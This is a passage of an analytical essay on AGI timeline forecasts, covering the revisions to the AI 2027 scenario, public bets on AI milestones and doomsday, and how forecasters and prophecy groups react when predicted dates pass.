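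Part of the error was comparing a modal year with later medians. The AI Futures Project also complained that reporters had attributed Lifland's forecast to Kokotajlo. The project's website showed the results of Lifland's assumptions by default, with a note beside the graph to that effect, but Kokotajlo was better known. Lifland later told the podcast that the most likely year for AGI had moved only to about 2028 or 2029.

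The team accepted some of the blame, since it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new modal year prominently. It switched the website to Kokotajlo's assumptions and pointed readers to a note it had added to the scenario in November. Careful readers could have found the correct information all along. Even the *Guardian* article described 2027 as a "most likely" guess and quoted Kokotajlo saying that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still". But a small delay to a forecast that was already later than 2027 would not have been newsworthy.

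### Marking the scenario against events

The authors put many figures in the scenario so that people could check it. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They judged most predictions without numbers to be on schedule. In July they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, and in August they put it between 70% and 90%, depending on the method.

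An event that the scenario places two years after publication would take 37 months at 65% of the pace, 32 months at 75% and about 27 months at 90%, so small changes in the grade move the implied dates by several months. In August, Kokotajlo calculated that 75% implied full automation of coding in mid-2027 and 60% implied early 2028.

Lifland and Kokotajlo had many choices to make in grading their own predictions. In February, averaging over individual predictions would have given 75% or 84%, but they averaged over categories of prediction and reported the lower, less favorable figure, which they thought more reliable. In August they dropped some predictions that had already come due, including those about benchmark scores in mid-2025, and described this as a minor change of method. It may well be minor, but it makes the new grade harder to compare with the previous one.

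They also listed predictions that were clearly wrong. In the scenario, the Chinese government gathers the country's AI companies into one project in mid-2026, but nothing like this seems to have happened. OpenBrain has by then protected itself against criminal gangs and disloyal staff, but the authors doubt that any real company is secure against its own AI agents. Their largest error was about how much attention the public would pay to AI. They suggested that they had chosen a poor survey to measure it, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. A reader objected that they mostly meet people who care about AI, so their impression could not replace the survey. A team member agreed that strangers should trust the survey more.

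The writer Ramez Naam, an outside critic, judged the scenario much more harshly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares it with figures on how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than in the scenario, and he finds the gap is widening. He says forecasters, including this team, have often been "stunningly accurate", but thinks they relied on benchmarks because no better data existed. His comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less detail.

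### Three revisions towards earlier dates

In the April 2026 update, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The changes were based partly on measurements, such as METR's tests, which showed the length of software task that AI can complete doubling about every four months, not every five and a half as the authors had assumed. They were also based on judgement. Kokotajlo lowered the length of task that AI must complete reliably before he would call coding automated from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that brings his forecast forward by about six months.

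The AI Futures Project also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who expected automation even sooner than it did. It reasoned that if nobody at the companies thought automated coding was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must count slightly in its favour. This reasoning is sound, but the weight should be small, because any large company will have a few optimists whether or not they are right.

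Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a simpler method in August. It starts from the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, which Kokotajlo put at 2. He assumed that the excess over 1 would double every five months and that coding would be fully automated when the factor reached 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time nearer three and a half months, which would give November 2027. Kokotajlo used five months, and so got the later date, partly out of deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

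Kokotajlo was struck that this method, one using METR's tests and one using company revenue gave nearly the same answer. But the same people chose the assumptions for all three. The AI Futures Project admitted that its forecasters might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views", although they had tried not to look at the results while choosing. Lifland had looked at one set of results before settling on his figures. This possible bias is a good reason to give the agreement between the methods less weight than Kokotajlo did.

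The biggest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed things down. By their definition, this arrives when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The update also put the chance of AI matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

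Their main reason was a METR report estimating that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. If that is right, AI is speeding up research by as much as it does in the scenario five months later. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version as commercially sensitive. METR also needs Anthropic's cooperation to get access. Readers therefore have to take the estimate on trust, and METR wouldn't be surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3.

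The people who reacted most strongly belong to a small circle who know and read one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though that doesn't make METR's estimate wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, who is close to this circle, thought in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that some people were overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little under 50%. He also thought they should have changed their views much of the way months earlier, since the companies had been openly describing their acceleration.

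### What Kokotajlo risked

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement that would have stopped him from criticising it. *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, puts the value of the shares he stood to lose at about $2 million. OpenAI let him keep them after an outcry online and among its staff, but he couldn't have known that would happen when he refused.

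The decision is strong evidence that he doesn't say these things for the money. It is weaker evidence that he believes his own date, because someone who thought OpenAI reckless might have refused to sign even if he expected AGI in 2045. He gave more direct evidence that February, when he wrote that he expected to need some money within three years, because by then there would be a 50% chance of AGI. He seems to have used the same date in planning his own life as he gave to the public.

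Reputation is also a reward. Kokotajlo's refusal made him a trusted figure among people who worry about AI, and the scenario brought him a large audience, including the US vice-president, JD Vance, who read it. Bold dates attract publicity for nonprofits as well as companies. If he has a motive to hold on to 2027, it is more likely to be his reputation than money.

### What the title fixed

In the nine months after AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for AGI from 2028 to the end of 2030. He should have been slower to move it if his reputation had locked him into the year that made him famous. If he had given AGI a 5% chance of arriving in those nine months and about 15% a year around 2028, ruling out those months would have moved his median only about two months later. The rest of the shift came from evidence and changes of judgement, which he announced publicly while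 newspapers were presenting them as a climbdown.

Lifland's record on this point is, if anything, better. In July 2025 he moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033, after evidence emerged that AI tools had slowed some programmers down and outsiders helped find errors in the team's model. Peter Johnson and titotal had both published or sent criticisms. Lifland rejected titotal's dismissal of the whole exercise but corrected the model, and the correction made 2027 look less likely.

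The return to 2027 is harder to interpret, because either pride or a real acceleration would produce it. The title of the November update ends with "After All", which sounds like vindication, though Kokotajlo wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry". People with no stake in the 2027 date moved in the same direction, and Mowshowitz's figure is only slightly lower than the team's. The 2025 revisions went against the authors' interest, so they are better evidence of open-mindedness than the 2026 revisions.

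The title "AI 2027" can't reflect its authors' later revisions. Lifland said that the name drew more attention to the exact year than the team had expected, and that some readers were annoyed to learn it wasn't the authors' median. Most people who know the title have never opened the page with the team's note about the modal year. Even a careful interviewer can reduce a forecast to a single year. Patel introduced his November 2026 episode by saying that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year". Earlier in the same introduction, Patel wrote only that Kokotajlo saw a better than 50% chance that AI more competent than any human expert would arrive before 2029, which could also mean 2028.

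In July 2026 the team published *AI 2040*, a proposal to delay superintelligence until that year by slowing research and making companies more open, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The team hopes for 2040 if governments act, but that spring it had moved its forecast to an earlier date. Someone who saw only the two titles could wrongly conclude that the forecast had moved 13 years later.

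The titles also don't mention that, since August 2026, the team's forecasts have been conditional on nobody slowing AI down. The authors are now campaigning for a slowdown. If they succeed and the predicted events don't happen in 2027, the year will still be in the title. They can fairly say that their forecast didn't apply, but nobody will be able to check whether it would otherwise have come true.

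## Public bets on AI dates

*AI 2027* gave dates that could be revised at any time, with no prior agreement on what would count as a mistake. People who bet on AI write down what would count as a mistake and what they will pay. Supporters of betting think this stops people from quietly adjusting their claims, but it might instead make them cling to those claims. A reader of *Tyler on the meta-lesson of our unemployment bet* (Caplan, 2016), Bryan Caplan's post about his bet with fellow economist Tyler Cowen, commented that betting locks people into a position because changing their minds after putting money on it would make them look inconsistent to themselves.

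Four public bets on AI give some evidence on both possibilities.

| Bettors | Agreed | What would have to happen | Stakes | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky against Caplan | January 2017 | AI outside human control ends the world before 2030 | Caplan paid $100, and gets $200 plus inflation if the world survives | Open |
| Two takers against Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu | April 2022 | AI passes at least two of seven milestones by 2026, or by 2030 | $500 against $500, and $1,500 against $500 | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 |
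| Barnett against Caplan | January 2023 | AI gets an A on five of six economics exams by 30 January 2029 | $500 each | Open, with Caplan far behind |
| Miles Brundage against Gary Marcus | December 2024 | AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | $20,000 against $2,000, for charity | Open |

### Turning a doomsday bet into a loan

Someone who predicts the end of the world can't profit from an ordinary bet on it. Suppose two people bet $100 each on whether AI will kill everyone by 2030. The pessimist loses $100 if it doesn't and can't collect if it does, so refusing the bet wouldn't show that she had doubts.

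The solution is for the optimist to pay first. He gives the pessimist $100 now, and she pays him $200 in 2030 if they are both still alive. As in the even-odds bet, she ends up $100 ahead if the world ends and $100 behind if it doesn't, but she can spend the money before the deadline. Caplan describes a bet on these terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface at the deadline.

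This arrangement is a loan, so its appeal depends on interest rates as well as beliefs about AI. Doubling $100 in thirteen years takes a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation, and Caplan regarded the deal mainly as a bet that interest rates would stay below that. For the borrower, a debt of $200 due in thirteen years is worth $155 today if the interest rate is 2% after inflation, and $106 if it is 5%. Yudkowsky received $100 for taking on that debt. At 2%, that is a fair price for someone who sees a 35% chance of never having to repay. At 5%, a 6% chance is enough, and a person with high-interest credit-card debt should accept the money even with no fear of AI. The bet is therefore weak evidence that Yudkowsky's median date was around 2030.

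Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI, accepted Caplan's terms with $250 in place of $100, as Caplan reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. In 2024 he agreed to a shorter loan on much harsher terms, which reveals more about his beliefs. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes the deal. The other bettor, who put the annual risk of human extinction at one in ten million, paid €10,000 up front. Colbourn or his heirs must pay back €20,000 plus inflation if any of them are alive at the end of 2027. That is about 20% a year, and even with interest rates at 5%, it is fair only to someone who sees a 40% chance of catastrophe within four years.

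Colbourn had other reasons to accept, though. The €10,000 went to PauseAI, so he was in effect borrowing to fund a cause he cares about. He also wanted attention, and said in the comments that a smaller sum wouldn't have had the same impact.

Even a bet structured as a loan can't improve a pessimist's reputation, because nobody will be left to credit Yudkowsky if he is right. If he is wrong, Caplan gets the credit. Someone who cares mainly about their reputation would therefore avoid such a bet even if they thought doom quite likely.

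### Bets that pay out in a richer world

Many people who expect AGI soon don't expect it to kill everyone, but the odds they accept in a bet can still differ from their beliefs if AGI makes money less valuable. One large recent bet is the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), agreed on X in August. William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Most of the economists surveyed on growth expected growth far below that, even if AI progressed rapidly.

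Odds of 4 to 1 imply a 20% chance. But if the economy grew by 15% in a year, the bettors might be so much richer that an extra dollar would be worth half as much to them as it is now. The $4 that MacAskill's side wins for each dollar staked would then feel like $2, and the bet would be worth taking only at a probability above 33%. The same adjustment applies to Moll. He would pay his losses in dollars he valued less, so he could sensibly take his side even if he thought the chance was 30%. An onlooker who reads 20% straight off the odds could be wrong about both of them. (MacAskill's winnings would go to charity, and what they would be worth there is a separate question.)

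The parties chose an official statistic to avoid arguments but still had to add several clauses. A rebound after a recession doesn't count. Only humans count toward the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems. If the government stops publishing the series, a neutral arbiter, not yet chosen, will decide the bet. Nobody has put the money aside, so the losers' reputations are the only guarantee of payment.

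### Barnett and Besiroglu concede

In April 2022 someone posted online that AI had a better than 30% chance of reaching extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 against that claim. They listed seven milestones: high scores on separate tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a training run costing $1 billion, a robot that could deal with dirty dishes at roughly human speed, and a self-driving Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. They offered to bet that no more than one would be reached by January 2026, at even odds, or by January 2030, at 3 to 1 in their favour.

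Readers objected that these odds didn't contradict the post. Someone who puts the chance of dangerous AI at 30% has no reason to accept a bet worth taking only if the chance of winning is above 50%, or above 75% for the later date. Barnett pointed out that the milestones were easier to reach than dangerous AI, but nobody knew how much easier. Another reader complained that even a person certain of winning the 2030 bet would tie up $3 for eight years to gain $1, a return of less than 4% a year.

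Barnett's bet was also a poor guide to what he thought would happen. After two people had accepted, he wrote that he expected to lose the 2030 bet. He had taken it because, at 3 to 1, he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even on average.

By November 2022 he thought he would probably lose both bets. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4 came out and almost three years before the earlier deadline. He said that a win on a technicality wouldn't be very interesting. Besiroglu conceded that December, and both men paid. One winner accepted the money but reserved the right to return it if the world turned out unexpectedly well.

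Neither man disputed the terms, although Barnett could have blamed the tests. He had relied on other people's statements that the mathematics test was very hard, and when he later looked at the problems, many were simple. In the comments on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, on the prediction site Manifold, he wrote that he lost because his timelines had been "simply too long" and he hadn't noticed that existing trends already pointed to defeat.

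Barnett's concession was more about the benchmarks than AGI itself. Three years later, a reader noted that AI had passed the milestones on benchmarks and mathematics but not those on dishes and driving. Barnett's median for AI that transforms the economy is still 2045, which is late by the standards of the people he bet against. But losing did change his view, and within nine months of offering to bet against fast progress, he was betting on it.

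### Caplan's exams

Barnett's new opponent was Caplan. ChatGPT had just got a D on Caplan's labour economics exam. Caplan wrote in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies are badly overhyped, and that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like mass hysteria. Barnett paid him $500 in advance, and Caplan must pay if an AI gets an A on at least five of his six latest midterms by the deadline. Caplan marks the papers, and another economist, Alex Tabarrok, hears appeals.

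GPT-4 took the same exam about three months later and scored 73 out of 100. An A required 60, and only three students had scored higher. Caplan had expected a C that year and a B in three years. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. He first suspected that the model had seen the answers in its training data, so he gave it a new exam. It scored 74 out of 90, another A. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan, 2023), the post reporting that result, opens with the biblical story of doubting Thomas.

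Caplan did not concede the bet. He thought he had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck, and he noted that inflation was reducing the real value of what he would have to repay. Since Barnett had already paid, Caplan lost nothing by waiting, and conceding would have ended a public record of winning every bet he had made for nearly two decades. This looks like reputational lock-in that affected only the payment, since he admitted his mistake about AI and exams within weeks, on the blog where he had made the claim.

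Caplan's scepticism about AI extends beyond exams. He has a $5,000 bet with Holden Karnofsky, running to the end of 2044, in which he holds that AI will be like electricity or the internet and take decades to have its full effect. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan says that he will judge whether it is "plausible" that Karnofsky's conditions came true, so Karnofsky is trusting him to interpret that word fairly, even if it means ruling against himself.

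### Marcus's record

Gary Marcus has challenged believers in early AGI to bet more often than anyone else discussed here. In June 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus accused Musk of misleading the public about how far AI still had to go in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. When Musk later guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025, Marcus offered another bet, and an investor offered to raise it to $10 million, according to Marcus's *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk doesn't seem to have accepted either offer.

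Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI after six years, did accept a bet with Marcus. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks for AI, such as following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Three of the ten are writing Pulitzer-worthy books, writing Oscar-worthy screenplays, and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. Brundage needs eight successes, so he can't win unless AI does at least one of these three, which almost no human could manage. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

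Brundage's odds are weaker evidence of his confidence than they look. Risking $20,000 to win $2,000 normally makes sense only if the chance of winning is above 91%, but both men promised to donate their full stakes whoever wins. The result therefore decides only who chooses the charities, and the men are risking their reputations rather than their money. The announcement also warns readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

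A panel with broad discretion will decide the outcome, and the two men have already revised the terms. After a mathematician objected to the task of translating proofs into a form that a computer can verify, they limited it to papers that rely on theorems already in formal libraries, which made the task easier for AI.

At the end of 2025, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus judged that no system had managed more than four of the ten tasks. By his own scoring, 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 were correct. He ruled out AGI in 2026 and 2027 and wrote that the economics of AI looked dubious. The revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic have risen steeply since then, although high revenue doesn't guarantee a profit.

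The bet would make it difficult for Marcus to change his claim later. In early 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who say AGI has arrived have weakened its definition. In their view, AGI originally meant flexible ability in unfamiliar situations, not success on a fixed set of tasks. Yet Marcus had agreed with Brundage that success on eight of ten listed tasks would be strong evidence of generality. The two positions are compatible, because the tasks are broad and the judges may consider how general the systems are. But if Brundage wins, Marcus can't easily say that the tasks were the wrong ones.

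In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus says he has always thought forecasts of imminent AGI were badly wrong, and blames the people who make them for giving AI companies free publicity. A sceptic who has said the same thing for years may find it hard to change his public position, or may have been right so far. Musk's date passed without the AI he described.

### Who has had to concede

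Sceptics made all the concessions here. The form of the bets explains this better than sceptics being more honest than believers or more often wrong. When people bet on whether AI will do something by a deadline, a success can settle the bet years early, but until one happens a believer can usually keep hoping until the last day.

Sceptics can also keep waiting when they bet that something will happen. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, the man who had bet on a crash was behind but still thought one fairly likely, though he now thought most customers might keep paying for their AI subscriptions even if investment slumped. One reader replied that the man could no longer win the bet because OpenAI and Anthropic had already earned too much.

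All these people also chose to risk being proved wrong in public, so they are probably more willing than most to admit a mistake. Freddie deBoer, a writer who doubts that AI will change much, offered a bet grudgingly. In the subtitle of *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, he calls betting the only way to get anyone to take scepticism seriously.

Of the believers here, Brundage and Colbourn have the earliest deadline, the end of 2027. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive then, they will owe €20,000 plus inflation in January 2028. Yudkowsky's $200 falls due two years later.

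## What forecasters did when dates passed

Unlike people who bet on AI, most AGI forecasters don't agree beforehand on what will count as a mistake, so when a date passes they can revise it, defend it or say nothing. Nobody can judge a forecast of 2060 yet, but several nearer dates have passed, and some forecasts were too early while others were too late.

### Too early and too late

Musk expected AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2025, and no such AI appeared. In Ord's 2017 exercise at Oxford, one of the eight staff gave a median date of 2024. That date passed too, although a median of 2024 leaves a 50% chance of a later date. Company leaders did better on nearer-term questions, and Todd estimates that they were at worst about a year early.

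The best record of forecasts that were too late comes from the 2022 tournament. By mid-2025 events had settled 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how likely each group had thought the AI results that actually occurred:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
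| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad is closer to the 1% Yudkowsky remembered than to the 5% or more given in the reply to him.

Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

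In all six cases the experts expected more change than the superforecasters. This made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology, and across all the questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. Perhaps people who study a technology tend to expect a lot from it, and the AI experts happened to study one that advanced quickly. Six results can't establish this, but they are a reason not to conclude from AI alone that enthusiasts forecast better.

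The AI results are also weaker evidence for the experts than they can seem. Experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did, and multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to 1. But multiplying them is right only if the results were independent, and all four probably happened because AI improved faster than expected. The fair ratio is therefore much closer to 4 to 1 than to 65 to 1.

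Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Someone who always expects little change can therefore build a good record and still be badly wrong about the one thing that changes quickly. This may partly explain the high marks Marcus gave his own predictions for 2025.

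The institute also checked whether more accurate participants held different views about long-term dangers, and found correlations close to zero. So accuracy on the questions settled so far gives little reason to trust one side's estimates of risk over the other's. The comparison didn't cover AGI dates.

### Why the Metaculus date moved

Metaculus has a question about "weakly general AI", a less demanding milestone than the first general AI system. In mid-2025 a commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a LessWrong forum post, quoted the median forecast as January 2027. By late July 2026 the median had moved 19 months later, to August 2028. Forecasters may have lost faith in AI, but a median can also move for several other reasons.

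The passing of time alone probably accounts for most of the change. In mid-2025 the median was about 19 months away. Suppose the crowd thinks that weakly general AI, if it hasn't arrived already, has the same chance of arriving each month. Then the median always stays 19 months ahead. Thirteen months later, the median would be February 2028 even if nobody had changed their view of AI. Only the remaining six months of the change would need another explanation.

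The forecast date for the first general AI system moved from July 2032 to October 2032 over about the same period. Under the same rule it should have moved later by almost a year, so forecasters seem to have grown slightly more optimistic about this question and slightly more pessimistic about the easier one. The rule is rough, especially for distant dates, but a general change of mood about AI would not easily explain shifts in opposite directions.

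A question's wording could make its forecast date drift later. The tournament's similar question, for example, required the AI to learn an old Atari game. If no company bothers to train its best model on such a game, a question like that stays open however capable the models become. A commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028* complained that people in AI safety quote the "weakly general" date as evidence that human-level AI is a few years away, without mentioning that the two milestones differ. Another warned that the quality of such forecasts "varies astronomically" from one question to the next.

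The crowd may also have changed. Suppose nine forecasters answer 2026, 2026, 2027, 2027, 2027, 2029, 2030, 2032 and 2035. The median is 2027. If four sceptics then join and answer 2035, the median becomes 2030, even though none of the original nine changed their forecast. About 1,800 people have forecast on the "weakly general" question, and a reader can't tell from the published median how many of them were forecasting a year earlier.

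### Whether forecasters moved together

Following the same people over time avoids confusing a change in their views with a change in who is forecasting. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor* (2026) tracks 13 people, along with Metaculus and the company's own forecast. FutureSearch, which sells AI research and forecasting tools, chose people who had published at least two precise forecasts with a range of uncertainty, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Cotra, Amodei, Hassabis, Bengio and Erdil. The milestone is AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, though FutureSearch admits that this is a stretch for some of the forecasters' definitions.

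Between 2023 and early 2025 most of the group moved their dates earlier. During 2025 the dates mostly moved later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026 everyone who changed their date moved it earlier again.

In February 2025, Kokotajlo, for one, began moving his date later. This was six months before the disappointing release of GPT-5, which people often associate with the move towards later dates and which may have added to it.

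If ten independent forecasters each moved their forecasts earlier or later at random, the chance of all ten moving the same way would be about 1 in 500. But these forecasters aren't independent, and they may simply have reacted to the same news, since they could all see that AI companies were advancing quickly in early 2026. It would have been harder to explain if half of them had moved later at that point.

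Some of the 13 forecasters also influence one another directly. Three wrote *AI 2027* together, and Cotra and Kokotajlo both defer in part to other forecasters, some of whom are on the chart. When the 13 forecasts move, the change may therefore reflect the judgement of far fewer people.

Knowing the order in which people changed their forecasts would help to separate shared evidence from imitation. A change within days of a new model's release was probably a response to the model, while imitation would be more likely if the change came a few weeks after a respected colleague's. But FutureSearch rounded all the forecasts to four points in time to keep the chart readable, so the chart can't show who changed first.

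The chart covers only people willing to change their minds in public. It leaves out anyone who gave a date in 2019 and never returned to the subject, as well as most famous people in AI, who rarely give precise dates or update them. The people it includes moved their dates both earlier and later, which is reassuring, but their record is little evidence of how everyone else reacts when a date passes.

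### The defences Tetlock's experts used

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied those reactions on a much larger scale. For almost twenty years he asked political and economic experts to give probabilities for three possible outcomes of events such as elections, then scored their forecasts. The experts barely did better than they would have by giving each outcome an equal chance. *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's 2005 book, describes how those who did worst explained their results. People who give AGI dates have offered similar explanations.

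Many experts said that they had nearly been right. The closest parallel among people with early AGI dates is the *AI 2027* team, which said that events were running somewhat behind its scenario, though it also gave a figure for how far behind they were and listed its errors. When AI does something earlier than a sceptic expected, the sceptic can question whether it really happened, as Caplan did until GPT-4 got an A on a second exam.

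Other experts claimed to have made "the right mistake", arguing that overestimating a danger is better than underestimating it. In the discussion of *Consider chilling out in 2028*, one commenter defended the attention given to very early dates by saying that those are the worlds in which people must act now. This is a reasonable argument for preparing early, but it doesn't make the date more accurate. Sceptics can defend a late date by arguing that it is usually right to expect little change. Caplan admitted that his rule about overhyped technologies had failed him, though he could have said that one exception didn't refute it.

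Tetlock's experts also complained that the questions had covered too short a period for their views to be proved right. Musk has promised self-driving Teslas year after year, which amounts to claiming each time that only the timing was off. The sceptic who bet on a crash in the AI market, and still expected one while he was losing, is in much the same position. This defence can be true in any single case, but Tetlock's experts held such different views of the long run that only a few of them could be right. The same applies to people who expect AGI within three years and people who expect language models to fail.

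One test of such a defence is whether the forecaster would accept it from an opponent. Tetlock's experts excused their own near misses, but hardly any of them suggested going easy on people who had made different predictions that also failed.

Tetlock found that the way experts thought mattered more than their experience or whether they were forecasting in their own field. He called experts who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs" and those who combine many small ideas "foxes". When an event surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%. If a result should reduce a person's confidence in a theory from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would go down to about 62% and a typical hedgehog to 74%. His 2002 chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* similarly found that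 experts who strongly preferred simple explanations and firm conclusions were more prone to overconfidence and to clinging to old beliefs.

The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts, because the hedgehogs' extreme mistakes cancelled out. This only works if the hedgehogs have different big ideas. In a community that formed around a single idea, such as that scaling is powerful or that AI hype is empty, the mistakes would mostly go in the same direction and averaging would not remove them.

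Many of the experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had. AGI forecasters' memories are probably no better. Kokotajlo misremembered which title he had wanted for *AI 2027*, and Hinton and Bengio gave their earlier dates only from memory. A written log can correct such memories, but few forecasters besides the AI Futures Project keep one.

### The flood that didn't come

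The best-known study of a failed prediction concerns a group who believed in flying saucers. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, said that extraterrestrials had warned her of a great flood on 21 December and would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe. Neither the saucers nor the flood came. Early on 21 December, Martin announced that she had received a new message that God had called off the flood because her group had spread so much light.

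In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologist Leon Festinger and his colleagues reported that members of a doomsday group made little effort to win converts before the predicted date, but kept their faith afterwards and began recruiting eagerly. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with the facts. People who have invested a great deal in a belief, and have friends who share it, can relieve the discomfort by persuading others. If the theory is right, we should expect believers in early AGI to become more certain, and to recruit harder, after their dates pass.

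Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, argues in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025) that the book's main claims are false and that its authors knew it. He used research notes from Festinger's papers that the archive had recently unsealed. The notes show that the group was recruiting well before the date. Martin had received messages in April telling her to spread the news, her followers wrote to magazines and planned a book, and she had clashed with the local police over her efforts to convert high-school students. After the date passed, according to Kelly, Martin took back the prophecy and the group soon dissolved.

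Kelly also found that the psychologists treated similar events differently. Early in December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, and the book places this in a period of little recruiting. On 18 December, Martin talked to an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book presents that as an example of how much energy the group was putting into winning converts.

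The researchers also influenced the outcome. Martin regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the prophecy failed, he pressed members to admit the failure, mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Charles Laughead, a doctor who had lost his job over his beliefs, followed him outside and said, "I've cut every bridge... I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back in and said his own doubts had gone. Martin cheered up at once and began writing the message about the cancelled flood.

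Not everyone accepts that Kelly's paper overturns the old account, as The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reported. A commenter in *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a forum discussion of the paper, suspected that Kelly exaggerates the differences, but had read neither the book nor the notes. But other evidence supports Kelly. Studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed prophecies did not increase recruiting and in several cases reduced it. Two influential reviews concluded that religious groups usually survive a failed prophecy, but Kelly objects that groups that collapse leave fewer traces for scholars to study. He also says that two of the five groups counted as survivors in one review broke up immediately and a third lost many members.

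The comparison with AGI forecasters is therefore weaker than it used to look, and part of it now suggests the opposite. If groups usually lose members and enthusiasm after a failed prophecy, people who worry about AI have good reason to fear a missed date, as Yudkowsky did when he objected to the title *AI 2027*. Survivorship bias applies to AGI forecasters too. Someone who expected AGI by 2024, lost interest and changed careers isn't on the forums explaining what went wrong, so the people who remain will look more stubborn than the whole group that once held the belief.

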